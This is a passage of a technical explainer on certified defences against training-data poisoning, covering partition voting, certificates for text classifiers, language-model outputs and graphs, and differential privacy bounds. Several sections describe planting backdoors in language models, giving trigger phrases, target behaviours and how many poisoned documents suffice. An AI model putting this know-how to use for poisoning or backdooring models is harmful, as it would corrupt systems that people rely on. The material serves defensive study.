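| Finite Aggregation, *d* = 32 | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off, *d* = 32 | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 21.97% |
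| 16 averaged models per partition | 800 | 61.00% | 50.94% | 25.97% |
| 16 averaged models with run-off | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 27.47% |
| 32 averaged models with run-off | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 47.61% |

The run-off alone strengthens the guarantee about as much as Finite Aggregation, which takes 16 times the training, and strengthens it more at a budget of 20. With 250 partitions, training the base models on one GPU took about three hours for the run-off and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with *d* = 16.

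The paper's largest claimed gain, more than 27 points over Finite Aggregation, comes from the last row. The run-off contributes only 0.66 points of it at a budget of 20, and the rest comes from averaging 32 models. That result looks odd, because going from 16 averaged models to 32 raised certified accuracy by about 20 points here but by less than one point on GTSRB with 50 partitions. Until someone repeats the experiment, a defender should plan on the gains in the rows with 16 models. Averaging also isn't always the better use of computation. With 250 partitions and *d* = 16, Finite Aggregation with a run-off reached 48.33% at a budget of ten, compared with 46.88% for averaging with a run-off.

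### One budget for the whole test set

The certificates described so far allow the attacker to choose a different poisoned training set for each test input. A collective certificate instead gives the largest number of predictions that a single poisoned training set can change.

Suppose six base models classify two photographs, and ties go to the right class. On the first, models 1, 2 and 3 vote for the right class, models 4 and 5 vote for a rival, and model 6 votes for a third class. On the second, models 4, 5 and 6 are right, models 1 and 2 vote for a rival, and model 3 votes for a third class. An attacker with one poisoned example can corrupt only one model. Changing the first answer requires corrupting model 1, 2 or 3, and changing the second requires corrupting model 4, 5 or 6. Either attack can succeed, so certified accuracy at a budget of one is 0%. But the attacker cannot change both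 answers, so at least 50% of the predictions will be right whichever model they corrupt.

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns this into an optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the attacker changes it, and the number of changes may not exceed the budget. Any base model trained on a changed example counts as fully under the attacker's control. A solver then searches for the set of changed examples that breaks the most predictions. Since the problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large test set, Chen and colleagues divide the test set into small batches, solve each one separately and add up the broken predictions. The total is a valid bound for any batch size. Larger batches give a stronger guarantee but take longer to solve, and batches of one input give the ordinary certificate.

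At a budget of one, the difference is small. For DPA with 50 partitions on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues calculated a guaranteed accuracy of 68.79% when the attacker must use the same attack against the whole test set, compared with 67.85% when each test input is certified separately. On MNIST there was no difference. Larger budgets leave more room for improvement, and Chen and colleagues report much stronger certificates in experiments on four datasets.

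A collective certificate suits a defender who cares about overall accuracy, such as the operator of a photo-sorting service. It does not identify which predictions will withstand poisoning, so it cannot guarantee the prediction for one particular face or malware file. It also applies to a fixed list of inputs and is only an estimate for future ones.

Chen and colleagues also propose "hash bagging", which assigns training examples to subsamples with several hash functions instead of random draws. In ordinary bagging, random draws put some examples in many more subsamples than others, and an attacker gains most by changing those. To train 100 models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs each, for example, a defender can split the dataset into 50 parts with one hash function and into 50 different parts with another. Each photograph is then used to train exactly two models, and the certificate no longer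 depends on chance.

### Counting the flips each model needs

DPA's assumption that one bad example can change any base model's vote is the hardest to remove, because the defender has to prove something about the training of each model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues have done this for label flipping. In their work, ScaLabelCert supplies facts about individual models, and EnsembleCert combines these facts into a certificate for the ensemble.

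EnsembleCert starts from a table that gives, for each base model and each class, the minimum number of labels an attacker would have to flip in that model's partition to make the model predict that class. Suppose five models have to tell 1s from 7s, and four vote for 1 while one votes for 7. The attacker has to change two of the four votes for 1. The standard certificate assumes that a single flip can change a vote, so it guarantees the prediction against only one flip. If the table shows that the four models would need 12, 15, 20 and 30 flips to change their votes, the smallest successful attack takes 12 + 15 = 27 flips, and the prediction is certified against 26.

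More classes give the attacker more choices. Moving a vote from the winner to the rival narrows the gap by two. Moving it to some third class narrows the gap by only one but may take far fewer flips. A model that voted for a third class can be turned to the rival, which also narrows the gap by one. The attacker's problem is to pick one option for each model so that the total cost is as low as possible and the gap closes:

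$$\min_{v_1,\dots,v_k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i(v_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i(v_i) \ge d + t$$

Here $v_i$ is the new vote of model *i*, $\rho_i(v_i)$ is the number of flips needed to produce that vote, and $g_i(v_i)$ is the number of votes by which it narrows the gap. The winner's original lead over the rival is *d*, and *t* is 1 if the winner would win a tie and 0 otherwise. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the items with the greatest total value under a weight limit. A standard algorithm solves it in time proportional to the square of the number of partitions. The defender repeats the calculation for each rival class, takes the smallest number of flips and subtracts one.

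The condition compares the rival only with the original winner. Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that requiring the rival to beat every class would give the same result. If a third class won under the smallest attack for one rival, then that third class could win with an attack no larger, and the defender's search over all rivals would find it.

Filling in the table of costs is the hard part. An ordinary neural network has no simple formula that links its training labels to its answers, but an extremely wide one behaves like a kernel method, which compares a new input with every training example. With the right loss function and strong enough regularisation, the answer of such a network for two classes is simply the sign of

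$$\sum_{i} y_i\, Q(x_i, x)$$

where $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the label of training example $x_i$, and *Q* measures how similar that example is to the input *x*. Each label contributes a fixed amount to the sum, and flipping it reverses the sign of its contribution. To find the minimum number of flips, ScaLabelCert sorts the labels by how much they support the current answer and flips the strongest first, until the contributions it has reversed exceed half of the original total. An earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training examples, whereas this one works for all of MNIST or CIFAR-10.

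With more than two classes, the minimum number of flips that changes a single model's answer can still be computed exactly. EnsembleCert also needs the minimum number that changes the answer to each particular class, which is much harder to compute. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower limits on this number, which nearly coincided in their experiments.

On CIFAR-10, the median number of certified flips was up to 26.5% higher with ten partitions than with 1,000 (219 against 173), but only with strong regularisation. With very weak regularisation, the median grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions. With the loss function used in support vector machines, the number of partitions hardly mattered on CIFAR-10.

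Some models could be certified without an ensemble. One support vector machine trained on all of CIFAR-10 kept some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas the standard certificate for an ensemble with 1,000 partitions can never exceed 500 flips. For telling 1s from 7s, a single regression model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack budget where the best ensemble of such models had none.

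These certificates cover only label flipping, and the CIFAR-10 features came from SimCLR, so the defender must trust the images. For a real network, the error shrinks only slowly as the network gets wider. Certification takes about five seconds per CIFAR-10 test image with 50 partitions and nearly two minutes with 500. In principle, the knapsack step could also handle an attacker who slightly alters training images, but nobody yet has an efficient way to compute the costs for that attack.

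For networks of ordinary width, a defender can fill in EnsembleCert's table using Abstract Gradient Training (2025), a method by Sosnin and others. At each training step, the method computes a range that contains each weight of the model under any attack within a given budget. After training, it turns these ranges into a lowest and highest possible score for each class. The prediction is certified if the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class. To find how many flips a base model can withstand, the defender repeats the procedure with larger budgets until certification fails. The largest certified budget is a safe lower limit for that model's entry in the table.

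The method's ranges widen with every step. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, they can become too wide to prove anything within a few training iterations, especially with many classes, and earlier tests had covered only small networks. Their own trial used a single linear layer on SimCLR features and a small number of partitions. Its certified accuracy was well above that of the standard certificate, so the approach is promising for small classifiers on top of a trusted feature extractor, but it cannot yet certify a deep network trained from scratch.

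### How much poison any defence can tolerate

The Lethal Dose Conjecture suggests that partitioning is close to the best possible defence, even though a few partitions, or none, can give a stronger guarantee than 1,000. Under the conjecture, the poison that *N* training examples can tolerate is at most some constant times *N*/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean examples that the best learning method needs. The limit applies to each input separately, so an easy digit can tolerate more poison than an ambiguous one. The conjecture assumes a strong attacker, who knows how the clean data are distributed and can both insert and delete examples.

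The argument for it starts from two possible worlds in which the same input has different correct answers. Suppose that changing a small fraction δ of the examples would turn one world's data into the other's. Wang and colleagues proved that a learner then needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell the worlds apart. They also proved that an attacker who changes, on average, a fraction δ of the training set can make one world's data look exactly like the other's, after which no method can recover the right answer. For example, if δ is about one in a thousand, a learner needs at least on the order of 1,000 clean examples, and poisoning about one example in a thousand is enough to defeat it.

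These two facts hold in general, but no one has proved that every classification problem contains a pair of worlds that fits them closely enough for the number of examples a learner needs to match the number an attacker must change. Wang and colleagues have shown this only for the three simple cases in the previous section.

DPA comes close to this limit because its certificate grows in proportion to it. If the right class leads by a fixed share of the votes from *N*/*n* partitions, say 40%, the certificate is half that lead, or 0.2 × *N*/*n*. Wang and colleagues also studied a nearest-neighbour defence, which compares an input with similar training images and had seemed far more robust than DPA at low clean accuracy. DPA reached similar certificates when they used a nearest-neighbour classifier as its base model, so the advantage had come from using a method that learns from fewer examples.

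EnsembleCert does not contradict any of this. The conjecture specifies how the limit grows with *N*/*n* but not the constant factor, and 219 flips is less than 1.3 times 173. The certified numbers are also far below *N*/*n*. With SimCLR features, base models trained on 50 labels correctly classified about three quarters of the CIFAR-10 test images, so *n* is at most a few dozen for a typical image and *N*/*n* is 1,000 or more. The conjecture that partitioning can come near the limit also doesn't rule out a single well-regularised model doing so.

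For label flipping, the result suggests that a defender who can compute how many flipped labels it takes to change each model's prediction should start with about ten partitions and strong regularisation. No comparable calculation exists for deep networks when an attacker can insert arbitrary images, and the number of partitions still limits what the defender can prove.

### Lowering the cost of training

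The run-off is the first thing to add to an existing ensemble, because it uses the same base models. Finite Aggregation and averaging multiply the amount of training by *d*, so they make sense only when the base models take little compute to train.

With a pretrained feature extractor from a trusted source, as in the bagging experiments with ImageNet features, each base model is only a small classifier and takes very little compute to train.

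If the base models must be full networks, the narrower layers that Wang and Feizi used save training time up to a point. On low-resolution ImageNet, total training time fell from 3.7 hours with three partitions to 2.9 with nine, but using 16 saved no more time. In theory, prediction with narrow networks should take no longer than with one full-width model. In practice it took longer, partly because the last layer has to compute scores for 1,000 classes. Its computation shrinks only in proportion to the width, while that of the other layers shrinks with the square of the width. With ten classes, the last layer matters much less. Processing 512 images at a time instead of 128 also cut the prediction time for 16 networks by about a third.

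DPA also requires less retraining when the data change. A new example falls into one partition, so the defender retrains only that partition's base model, whereas Finite Aggregation requires retraining *d* models.

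## Voting with language models and on graphs

In image classification, each base model picks one label from a short list, and the training examples are independent. A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens (words or parts of words), choosing each from tens of thousands. In a graph, such as a network of papers that cite each other, much of the information lies in the links, and partitioning the training data breaks up those links. Voting can still give guarantees in both settings, but the defender has to change what the models vote on or what they train on.

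### Splitting texts by word

A text classifier gives one label per text, so DPA applies to it directly, but an attacker can poison too many texts for DPA to handle well. HSOL, a dataset for detecting toxic language, has 5,823 training texts. An attacker who adds a trigger word to 1% of them changes 58 texts, and DPA would need at least 116 partitions of about 50 short texts each to certify any prediction against this attack.

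Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *TextGuard*, divide the words instead of the texts:

1. Hash each word to get a group number from 1 to *m*, so that the same word always goes to the same group.
2. Split every training text into *m* shorter texts, one per group. Each keeps the original label, and its words go into a fixed order.
3. Train one base model on each group's short texts.
4. Split each new input in the same way, give every part to its own base model, and take a majority vote.

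If the trigger is the word "cf", only one base model receives it, however many training texts contain it. The certificate uses the DPA formula but counts trigger words instead of training examples. With seven groups, it can cover up to three trigger words. Unlike a DPA certificate, it also covers inputs with the trigger added. Sorting the words stops an attacker from using an unusual word order as the trigger.

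With a one-word trigger in 10% of the training texts, TextGuard's certified accuracy was 60% on HSOL, 36% on film reviews and 75% on news topics. DPA and bagging had a certified accuracy of 0% on all three. However, short fragments of text are hard to classify. With seven groups and the same 10% of labels corrupted, TextGuard's accuracy on HSOL without a trigger was 76%, compared with 97% for an ordinary model.

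The guarantee compares the ensemble with one trained on the same wrong labels but without the trigger, so it does not cover harm from the wrong labels themselves. It also assumes that the attacker only inserts and reorders words. Pei and colleagues also tested a more accurate version without a certificate, which keeps the word order and splits up only suspicious words. Its clean accuracy on HSOL was about 92%. An attack that rewrites sentences into a particular grammatical structure still succeeded against it 44% of the time, down from 98% without a defence.

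### Why tokens cannot have separate certificates

When the output is a whole answer, applying the DPA formula to each token as if it were a separate classification is unsound, because the votes for each token depend on the tokens before it. If poison changes the second token, every base model continues from a different beginning, and the votes that the defender counted for the fifth token no longer apply. If the dose in a medical answer has a certificate of 20 but an earlier word has a certificate of three, the higher certificate does not protect the dose once poison changes the earlier word.

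A defender can certify the opening tokens of an answer together by taking the smallest of their certificates. If the poisoning stays within that limit, the first token cannot change, so the models vote on the second token after the same beginning. The second token cannot change either, and the same reasoning applies to each remaining token in the opening.

Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability, meaning that no attack within the budget changes any token. It is often stricter than a defender needs, since a refusal that starts with "I" is as safe as one that starts with "Sorry". They therefore define a second property, validity, meaning that no attack within the budget can make the ensemble produce a particular harmful output. Their method for certifying validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), calculates how many votes an attacker would have to move to make a chosen token win.

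Suppose 20 base models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, and the attacker wants the reply to begin with "Sure". The cheapest attack always takes a vote from whichever word is in the lead and gives it to "Sure":

| Models corrupted | "Sorry" | "I" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
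| 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

If "Sure" loses ties, the attacker must corrupt six models to force that word, so the reply is certified not to begin with "Sure" under any five changes to the training data. The reply's stability certificate is zero, because moving one vote from "Sorry" to "I" changes the first word.

In general, if the target token *t* starts with $n_t$ votes and loses ties, the attacker needs the smallest *r* for which

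$$\sum_{c \neq t} \max\bigl(0,\; n_c - (n_t + r - 1)\bigr) \le r$$

After *r* changes the target has $n_t + r$ votes, so every other token must have at most $n_t + r - 1$. The left side counts the votes the attacker must take away to achieve this, and the attacker can take away only *r*. The certificate is *r* − 1.

The defender feeds a harmful sentence to the base models one token at a time and calculates at each position how many changes would produce the next token. Ghitu and Wicker use the smallest of these numbers, which is cautious. An attacker has to produce every token in the sentence, so even the largest number would be a valid bound. The certificate covers only the exact wording, so a paraphrase of the same dangerous advice needs its own calculation. Validity is therefore most useful when a defender can list the harmful outputs.

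### Tests on tool calls and preference training

Tool calling suits voting because a software agent has to choose from a fixed list of tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of requests and correct tool calls into 500 partitions of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a language model with a billion parameters, on each partition, and counted every valid tool call other than the correct one as harmful.

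The ensemble chose the right tool for 67% of requests, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The median radius, which is the number of training examples an attacker would have to change to produce a different valid call, was 249. This is 0.5% of the training data and almost the maximum possible with 500 partitions. The models must therefore have voted almost unanimously on at least half of the requests, though some of those calls may still be wrong.

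The guarantees were much weaker for preference training, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model which kind of answer people prefer. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public set of such pairs into 20 partitions and trained three small models on it. The table gives the share of test prompts for which the first token was certified as stable, with a plain vote and with a run-off between the top two tokens:

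| Model | Plain vote, 1 change | Plain vote, 9 changes | Run-off, 1 change | Run-off, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.64% | 45.54% | 100% | 62.01% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.30% | 9.60% | 100% | 42.41% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.81% | 22.54% | 100% | 53.86% |

The run-off helps a great deal, but the certified opening of an answer still averaged only about eight tokens at a budget of one and about one token at a budget of nine.

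Validity could be guaranteed for more prompts than stability. At a budget of five changes, the plain vote kept the first token stable for 45–70% of prompts, while TPA certified for 96–99% that the first token could not become that of a specified unsafe answer. TPA's share fell to 26–55% at nine changes, but a collective certificate, which makes the attacker use one budget across a batch of 100 prompts, raised it to 93–99%. The published formula for the collective certificate gives the share of prompts an attacker can break, so the guaranteed share is one minus the result.

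Ghitu and Wicker conclude that ordinary fine-tuning is more secure than preference training. But the two were tested on different tasks, one a choice among 150 tools and the other open-ended writing, so the difference in security may not come from the training method.

They also attacked the preference-trained models, poisoning about 10% of the pairs so that the phrase "What do you think?" would make a model mention a chosen company, person or topic. They measured success as the increase in such mentions over a clean model. The most successful attack, which made OLMo-1B mention Tesla, had a success rate of 48.9% on a single model and 5.73% on the 20-model ensemble. The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons.

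This drop is evidence, but not proof, that voting helps. The certificates for 20 partitions cover at most ten changes, so they don't apply here, where the poison reached every partition. The single model also trained for 5,000 steps and each base model for only 250, so the base models may have resisted the backdoor partly because they learned less overall. A single model trained for 250 steps would have been a useful comparison.

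### How much poison an ensemble might absorb

The certificates assume that one bad example is enough to corrupt a base model, but language models seem to need many more. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, gave the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor and 100 did not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

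Fine-tuning gave a similar result. To make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, the researchers needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

This is bad for a single model but encouraging for an ensemble. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, the attacker has to get enough of them into the training data of each base model they want to corrupt. Partitioning would achieve little if success depended on the percentage instead, because a hash gives each partition about the same percentage of poisoned data as the whole dataset.

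Suppose that *b* poisoned examples plant a backdoor in one base model and that fewer have no effect. An attacker who can choose which partitions the examples land in needs about *bk*/2 of them to corrupt just over half of the *k* models. Without that choice, the attacker needs about *bk*, because the hash spreads the poison evenly and all the partitions reach *b* at about the same time. With 20 partitions and a *b* of 50 to 90 fine-tuning examples, the attacker needs 550–990 examples if they can choose the partitions and 1,000–1,800 if they can't. If *b* is 250 pretraining documents, the attacker needs 2,750 or 5,000 documents, respectively.

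These are not guarantees, and they depend on several assumptions:

- The dose must stay the same when a base model has only a small partition to train on. The smallest fine-tuning set in the study had 1,000 examples.
- The clean models must all agree. If their votes are split, fewer corrupted models can win.
- The corrupted models must also agree. A backdoor that produces random gibberish would scatter their votes, so the attacker needs one that produces a fixed output.
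- The training settings must not change the dose. In one test on GPT-3.5-turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 examples as the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step.

Other experiments do not fit the illustration neatly. In Wang and Feizi's tests on ImageNet, 24 poisoned images per partition were enough when the trigger was a large black square. The attack on preference training mostly failed, even though each OLMo base model processed about 2,000 poisoned pairs, counting repeats. A defender would have to measure the dose for their own model and task.

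### The shared pretrained model

Ghitu and Wicker partition only the data for fine-tuning and preference training. All their base models start from the same pretrained model, which the guarantee does not cover, and a backdoor in it could affect every vote. The same is true of TextGuard, whose base models all start from pretrained BERT. For the guarantee to cover pretraining, a defender would have to pretrain every base model separately on its own part of the corpus.

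Clean training after pretraining does not reliably solve this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuning on examples that contradicted the backdoor almost removed it from a 6.9-billion-parameter model. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive later clean training. The usefulness of a certificate for fine-tuning data therefore depends on how trustworthy the pretrained model is.

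### Delay

The 500-model ensemble took 150 seconds per answer on one GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the base models in parallel on many GPUs could in principle bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but they all have to vote on each token before any of them can start on the next.

Ghitu and Wicker tried two ways to reduce the delay. First, they fine-tuned only the last three layers of each model, so that the ensemble could share the computation of the first 13. Answers came about six times faster, but accuracy fell from 67% to 54% and the median radius from 249 to 163. Second, they had each model generate five tokens on its own before the ensemble voted on the whole phrase. This cut the computation for validity certificates to about a fifth and gave similar guarantees. With much longer phrases, models would word equivalent answers differently, which would split the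 vote.

A defender can also use the ensemble only to produce training data. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, fine-tune one model on each supplier's dataset, generate new answers from what these models agree on, and train a single fresh model on those answers. In their simplest rule, the score of each possible next token is the lowest probability any model gives it, so one model cannot give a token a high score on its own.

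In one test, two datasets both taught a model to end its answers with a joke, and each also taught a different unwanted opening word. The final model ended 94.1% of 320 answers with a joke and never used either opening word. Only one model has to run when a user asks a question, so the delay disappears.

The certificate does not cover the final model, because that model learns from answers to every supplier's prompts and no vote limits what one example can do to it. Narang and colleagues consider a supplier who may corrupt every example in a dataset, and a guarantee against ten changed examples does not help against such an attacker. A defender who knows where each example came from could instead give each supplier its own partition and use the DPA formula to calculate how many hostile suppliers the defence can tolerate. With five suppliers, it could tolerate at most two hostile ones, and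 an attacker who posed as several suppliers could defeat it.

### Graphs

In a citation network, each paper is a node and each citation is a link (or edge). The task is to predict the topics of unlabelled papers. A graph neural network does this by combining each paper's words with information from its neighbours. An attacker can flip some of the known labels or add and remove links.

DPA's proof requires only a limit on how many partitions one change can alter, so the examples need not be independent. Gosch and colleagues assign each label to a partition by hashing the words of its paper, and each link by hashing the words of the two papers it joins. Each label or link then falls into exactly one partition, so the usual certificate applies. Flipping a label, adding a link or removing a link counts as one change, and redirecting a link counts as two. The certificate holds only if the attacker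 cannot change the papers' words, and it does not cover newly inserted papers.

Voting is difficult on graphs because they usually have few labels and few links. Cora-ML, a standard test graph, has 2,810 papers on seven topics, and Gosch and colleagues trained on 843 labels. With 80 partitions, each base model gets about ten labels, and the ensemble's accuracy is only about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model trained on all the data. Beyond about 50 partitions, hardly any papers within a partition are still linked.

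Their method, ST-GPA, fills each partition with artificial labels or links before training. For labels, it first spreads the known labels along the citations by repeating

$$S^{(i+1)} = \alpha \tilde A S^{(i)} + (1-\alpha) Y$$

Here *Y* holds the known labels, *S* holds each paper's score for each topic, and $\tilde A$ is a table of the links, scaled so that well-connected papers do not dominate. With α = 0.9, each paper's new scores come mostly from its neighbours. The highest-scoring papers for each topic, 50 by default, get that topic as a pseudo-label. A graph network is then trained on the enlarged set, and its most confident predictions become further pseudo-labels. This order works best because ten labels are too few to train a network but enough to spread along links.

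When links are partitioned, a first network trains on the few links left in the partition and predicts every paper's topic. ST-GPA then links the pairs of papers most likely to share a topic and trains a second network on the result. This adds up to 20 times as many links as the original graph had. All the artificial data comes from trusted data and one partition's labels or links, so a poisoned label or link still affects only one vote.

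Against label flipping, this brought clean accuracy back to about 80%, as good as the single network on Cora-ML. Certified accuracy also fell much more slowly as the budget grew, up to the limit of 40 flips for 80 partitions. With 40 partitions and a newer type of graph network, ST-GPA raised certified accuracy from 20% to over 70%. ST-GPA makes partitioning practical for defenders who trust the links but not the labels.

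The case for using it against changed links is weaker. Networks that ignore links are immune to any attack on them, and they were right 68–74% of the time on the four main datasets. ST-GPA's ensembles were right about 76% of the time. They can use 800 partitions and so certify against up to 400 changed links, but they are only a few percentage points more accurate than networks that ignore links.

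Protection against both attacks at once works on PubMed, a network of 19,717 papers. On the smaller networks, labels and links are so scarce that the limit is about ten partitions, and Gosch and colleagues could certify almost nothing against even one change. ST-GPA also relies on linked papers usually sharing a topic, so it does not suit networks where links mostly join dissimilar items. Adding artificial links takes too much time and memory on very large graphs, though the label method worked on one with 169,343 papers.

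## What differential privacy guarantees against poisoned examples

In a DPA ensemble, a poisoned example can affect only one vote. Differentially private training instead uses every example to train the same model, and adds random noise that hides most of what any one example contributes.

### Why a limit on leaks is also a limit on poison

A training procedure that uses random noise can produce many different models from the same data. Differential privacy compares how likely those models are under two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one example. The procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

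$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The condition applies in both directions, because either dataset can take the place of *D*.

For privacy, the two datasets might be a hospital's records with and without one patient. If both produce any given kind of model with nearly the same probability, nobody can tell from the model whether that patient was in the data. For poisoning, *D′* is the clean data and *D* is the same data with one poisoned example. If that example noticeably changed the model, someone could tell from the model that it was there, so a training procedure that hides the example's presence also prevents an attacker from using it to change the model noticeably.

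Suppose *S* contains all the models that classify a particular stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and that training on clean data produces such a model 0.1% of the time. One poisoned example can raise that probability to at most 0.1% × e<sup>ε</sup>, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the limit is 0.27%. With ε = 8, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 2,981, so the limit is above 100% and doesn't restrict the probability.

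### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD trains a model in thousands of small steps, and each step has five parts:

1. Sample a batch by including each training example with a small probability *q*.
2. Compute the gradient of each sampled example separately. If it is longer than a fixed limit *L*, shrink it to length *L*.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise to every number in the sum, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ*L*.
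5. Change the model's weights by a small multiple η of the result.

Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, writes the whole step as

$$\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}-\eta\Bigl(\sum_{d\in D_i}\mathrm{clip}(g_d,L)+\xi_i\Bigr),\qquad \mathrm{clip}(g,L)=\frac{g}{\max\{1,\lVert g\rVert/L\}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the list of weights after step *i*, $D_i$ is the batch, $g_d$ is the gradient of example *d* and $\xi_i$ is the noise.

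Clipping limits an example's influence, and the noise hides what is left. Without clipping, a mislabelled image could have a gradient large enough to overwhelm any fixed amount of noise. The noise is also needed because clipping alone would still let an attacker push the weights by a small, predictable amount each time the poisoned example came up. Sampling helps too, because an example has no direct effect on a step that leaves it out. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and batches of about 128, each photograph is used in roughly one step in 390.

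As with DPA, implementation details can invalidate the guarantee. Batch normalisation, a common type of network layer, rescales each image's values using averages over the batch, so one image affects the gradients of the others and clipping no longer limits its influence. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) avoids this in its experiments by freezing the averages at their pretrained values.

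The privacy calculation must also match how the code draws its batches. Many programs use fixed-size batches, in which an added example replaces another. According to Ganesh, each added example in the batch can then shift the sum by up to 2*L* instead of *L*.

The noise must also stay secret, because an attacker who knew it in advance could choose poisoned examples to suit it. A DPA defender, by contrast, can publish the random seeds.

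### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used the definition of differential privacy to derive a limit on what an attacker can achieve. They assume the attacker knows the whole training set, the training procedure and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise itself. The attacker may make up to *k* changes, each of which modifies, adds or deletes one example.

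Let *C* be a cost that the attacker wants to reduce and that is never negative. It could be 1 if the trained model reads a certain stop sign correctly and 0 if it does not. Let *J*(*D*) be the average of *C* over the random noise, which in this case is the probability of a correct reading. If δ is zero, then for any poisoned dataset $\tilde D$ with at most *k* changes,

$$J(\tilde D)\ge e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D)$$

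The proof has three steps:

1. Pick any threshold *a* and let *S* be the set of models whose cost is above *a*. By the definition of differential privacy, one change to the data can reduce the probability of *S* by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>.
2. The average of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve that gives, for each *a*, the probability of exceeding *a*. One change lowers this curve by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup> at every point, so it lowers the average by at most the same factor.
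3. An attacker can get from the clean data to the poisoned data by making *k* changes one after another. Together they reduce the average cost by a factor of at most e<sup>*k*ε</sup>.

To reduce the cost by a factor of τ, the attacker needs at least (ln τ)/ε changes, rounded up. For a tenfold reduction, this is about 2.30/ε before rounding.

The theorem also covers an attacker who wants to make some outcome more common, since *k* changes can multiply its probability by at most e<sup>*k*ε</sup>. The table gives the minimum number of changes for one attack of each kind:

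| ε | To cut correct readings from 90% to 9% | To raise misreadings from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 63 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

At an ε of 8, a common choice in private deep learning, the theorem gives almost no formal protection, because it doesn't rule out a successful attack with a single example. To guarantee that a tenfold reduction takes at least 100 changes, the defender would need an ε of about 0.023, which requires far more noise.

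One poisoned example would not necessarily succeed at ε = 8. The theorem only rules out attacks that use too few poisoned examples, and Ma and colleagues found that their own attacks, on simpler private models, did less damage than the theorem allows.

DP-SGD normally has a small positive δ, which weakens the bound. If the cost is never more than $\bar C$, the limit becomes

$$J(\tilde D)\ge \max\Bigl\{e^{-k\varepsilon}\Bigl(J(D)+\frac{\bar C\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\Bigr)-\frac{\bar C\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},\;0\Bigr\}$$

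When δ is zero, the attacker can never reduce the average cost to zero. If δ is positive, however, the bound reaches zero after a finite number of changes, which is 92 for the stop sign with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. The difference hardly matters here, because at 92 changes the bound without δ would already be below 0.01%, and a tenfold reduction still takes at least 24 changes.

δ matters more for behaviour that clean data would never produce, such as a backdoor with a very specific output. If δ is zero, an impossible outcome stays impossible however much poison the attacker adds. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, ten changes could in principle give it a probability of up to 13%.

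### From one example to a group

Group privacy is a guarantee that covers several examples at once. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-private for one example, it is (*k*ε, *k*e<sup>*k*ε</sup>δ)-private for *k* examples. This standard rule follows from the same chain of single changes as the proof above.

This rule works for any private procedure, but it is loose because it uses only a single pair of ε and δ values and ignores how the training works. It can also cause numerical errors. In Ganesh's example of a 2,000-step run with a sampling probability of 1% and σ = 1, a widely used privacy library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more examples, although the true value is finite.

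Ganesh instead analyses the group directly. At each step, the number of poisoned examples in the batch follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *k* tosses of a biased coin. Three poisoned examples in a batch can shift the sum by at most 3*L*. A program calculates how well the noise hides these shifts in one step, then combines the results over all the steps.

*Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, by Jiang, Luo and colleagues, reports that the direct calculation reduced the noise needed for a given group guarantee by a factor of more than ten in several settings. The usual ε and δ alone are not enough to judge protection against several poisoned examples. Two training runs with identical values can protect groups very differently, because group protection depends on the sampling rate and the noise separately.

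### A certificate for one prediction

Ma and colleagues' theorem limits probabilities over all the models that training might have produced. It does not guarantee any prediction of the one model that a defender deploys. To certify a prediction, the defender uses randomized smoothing, with the random noise inside the training procedure:

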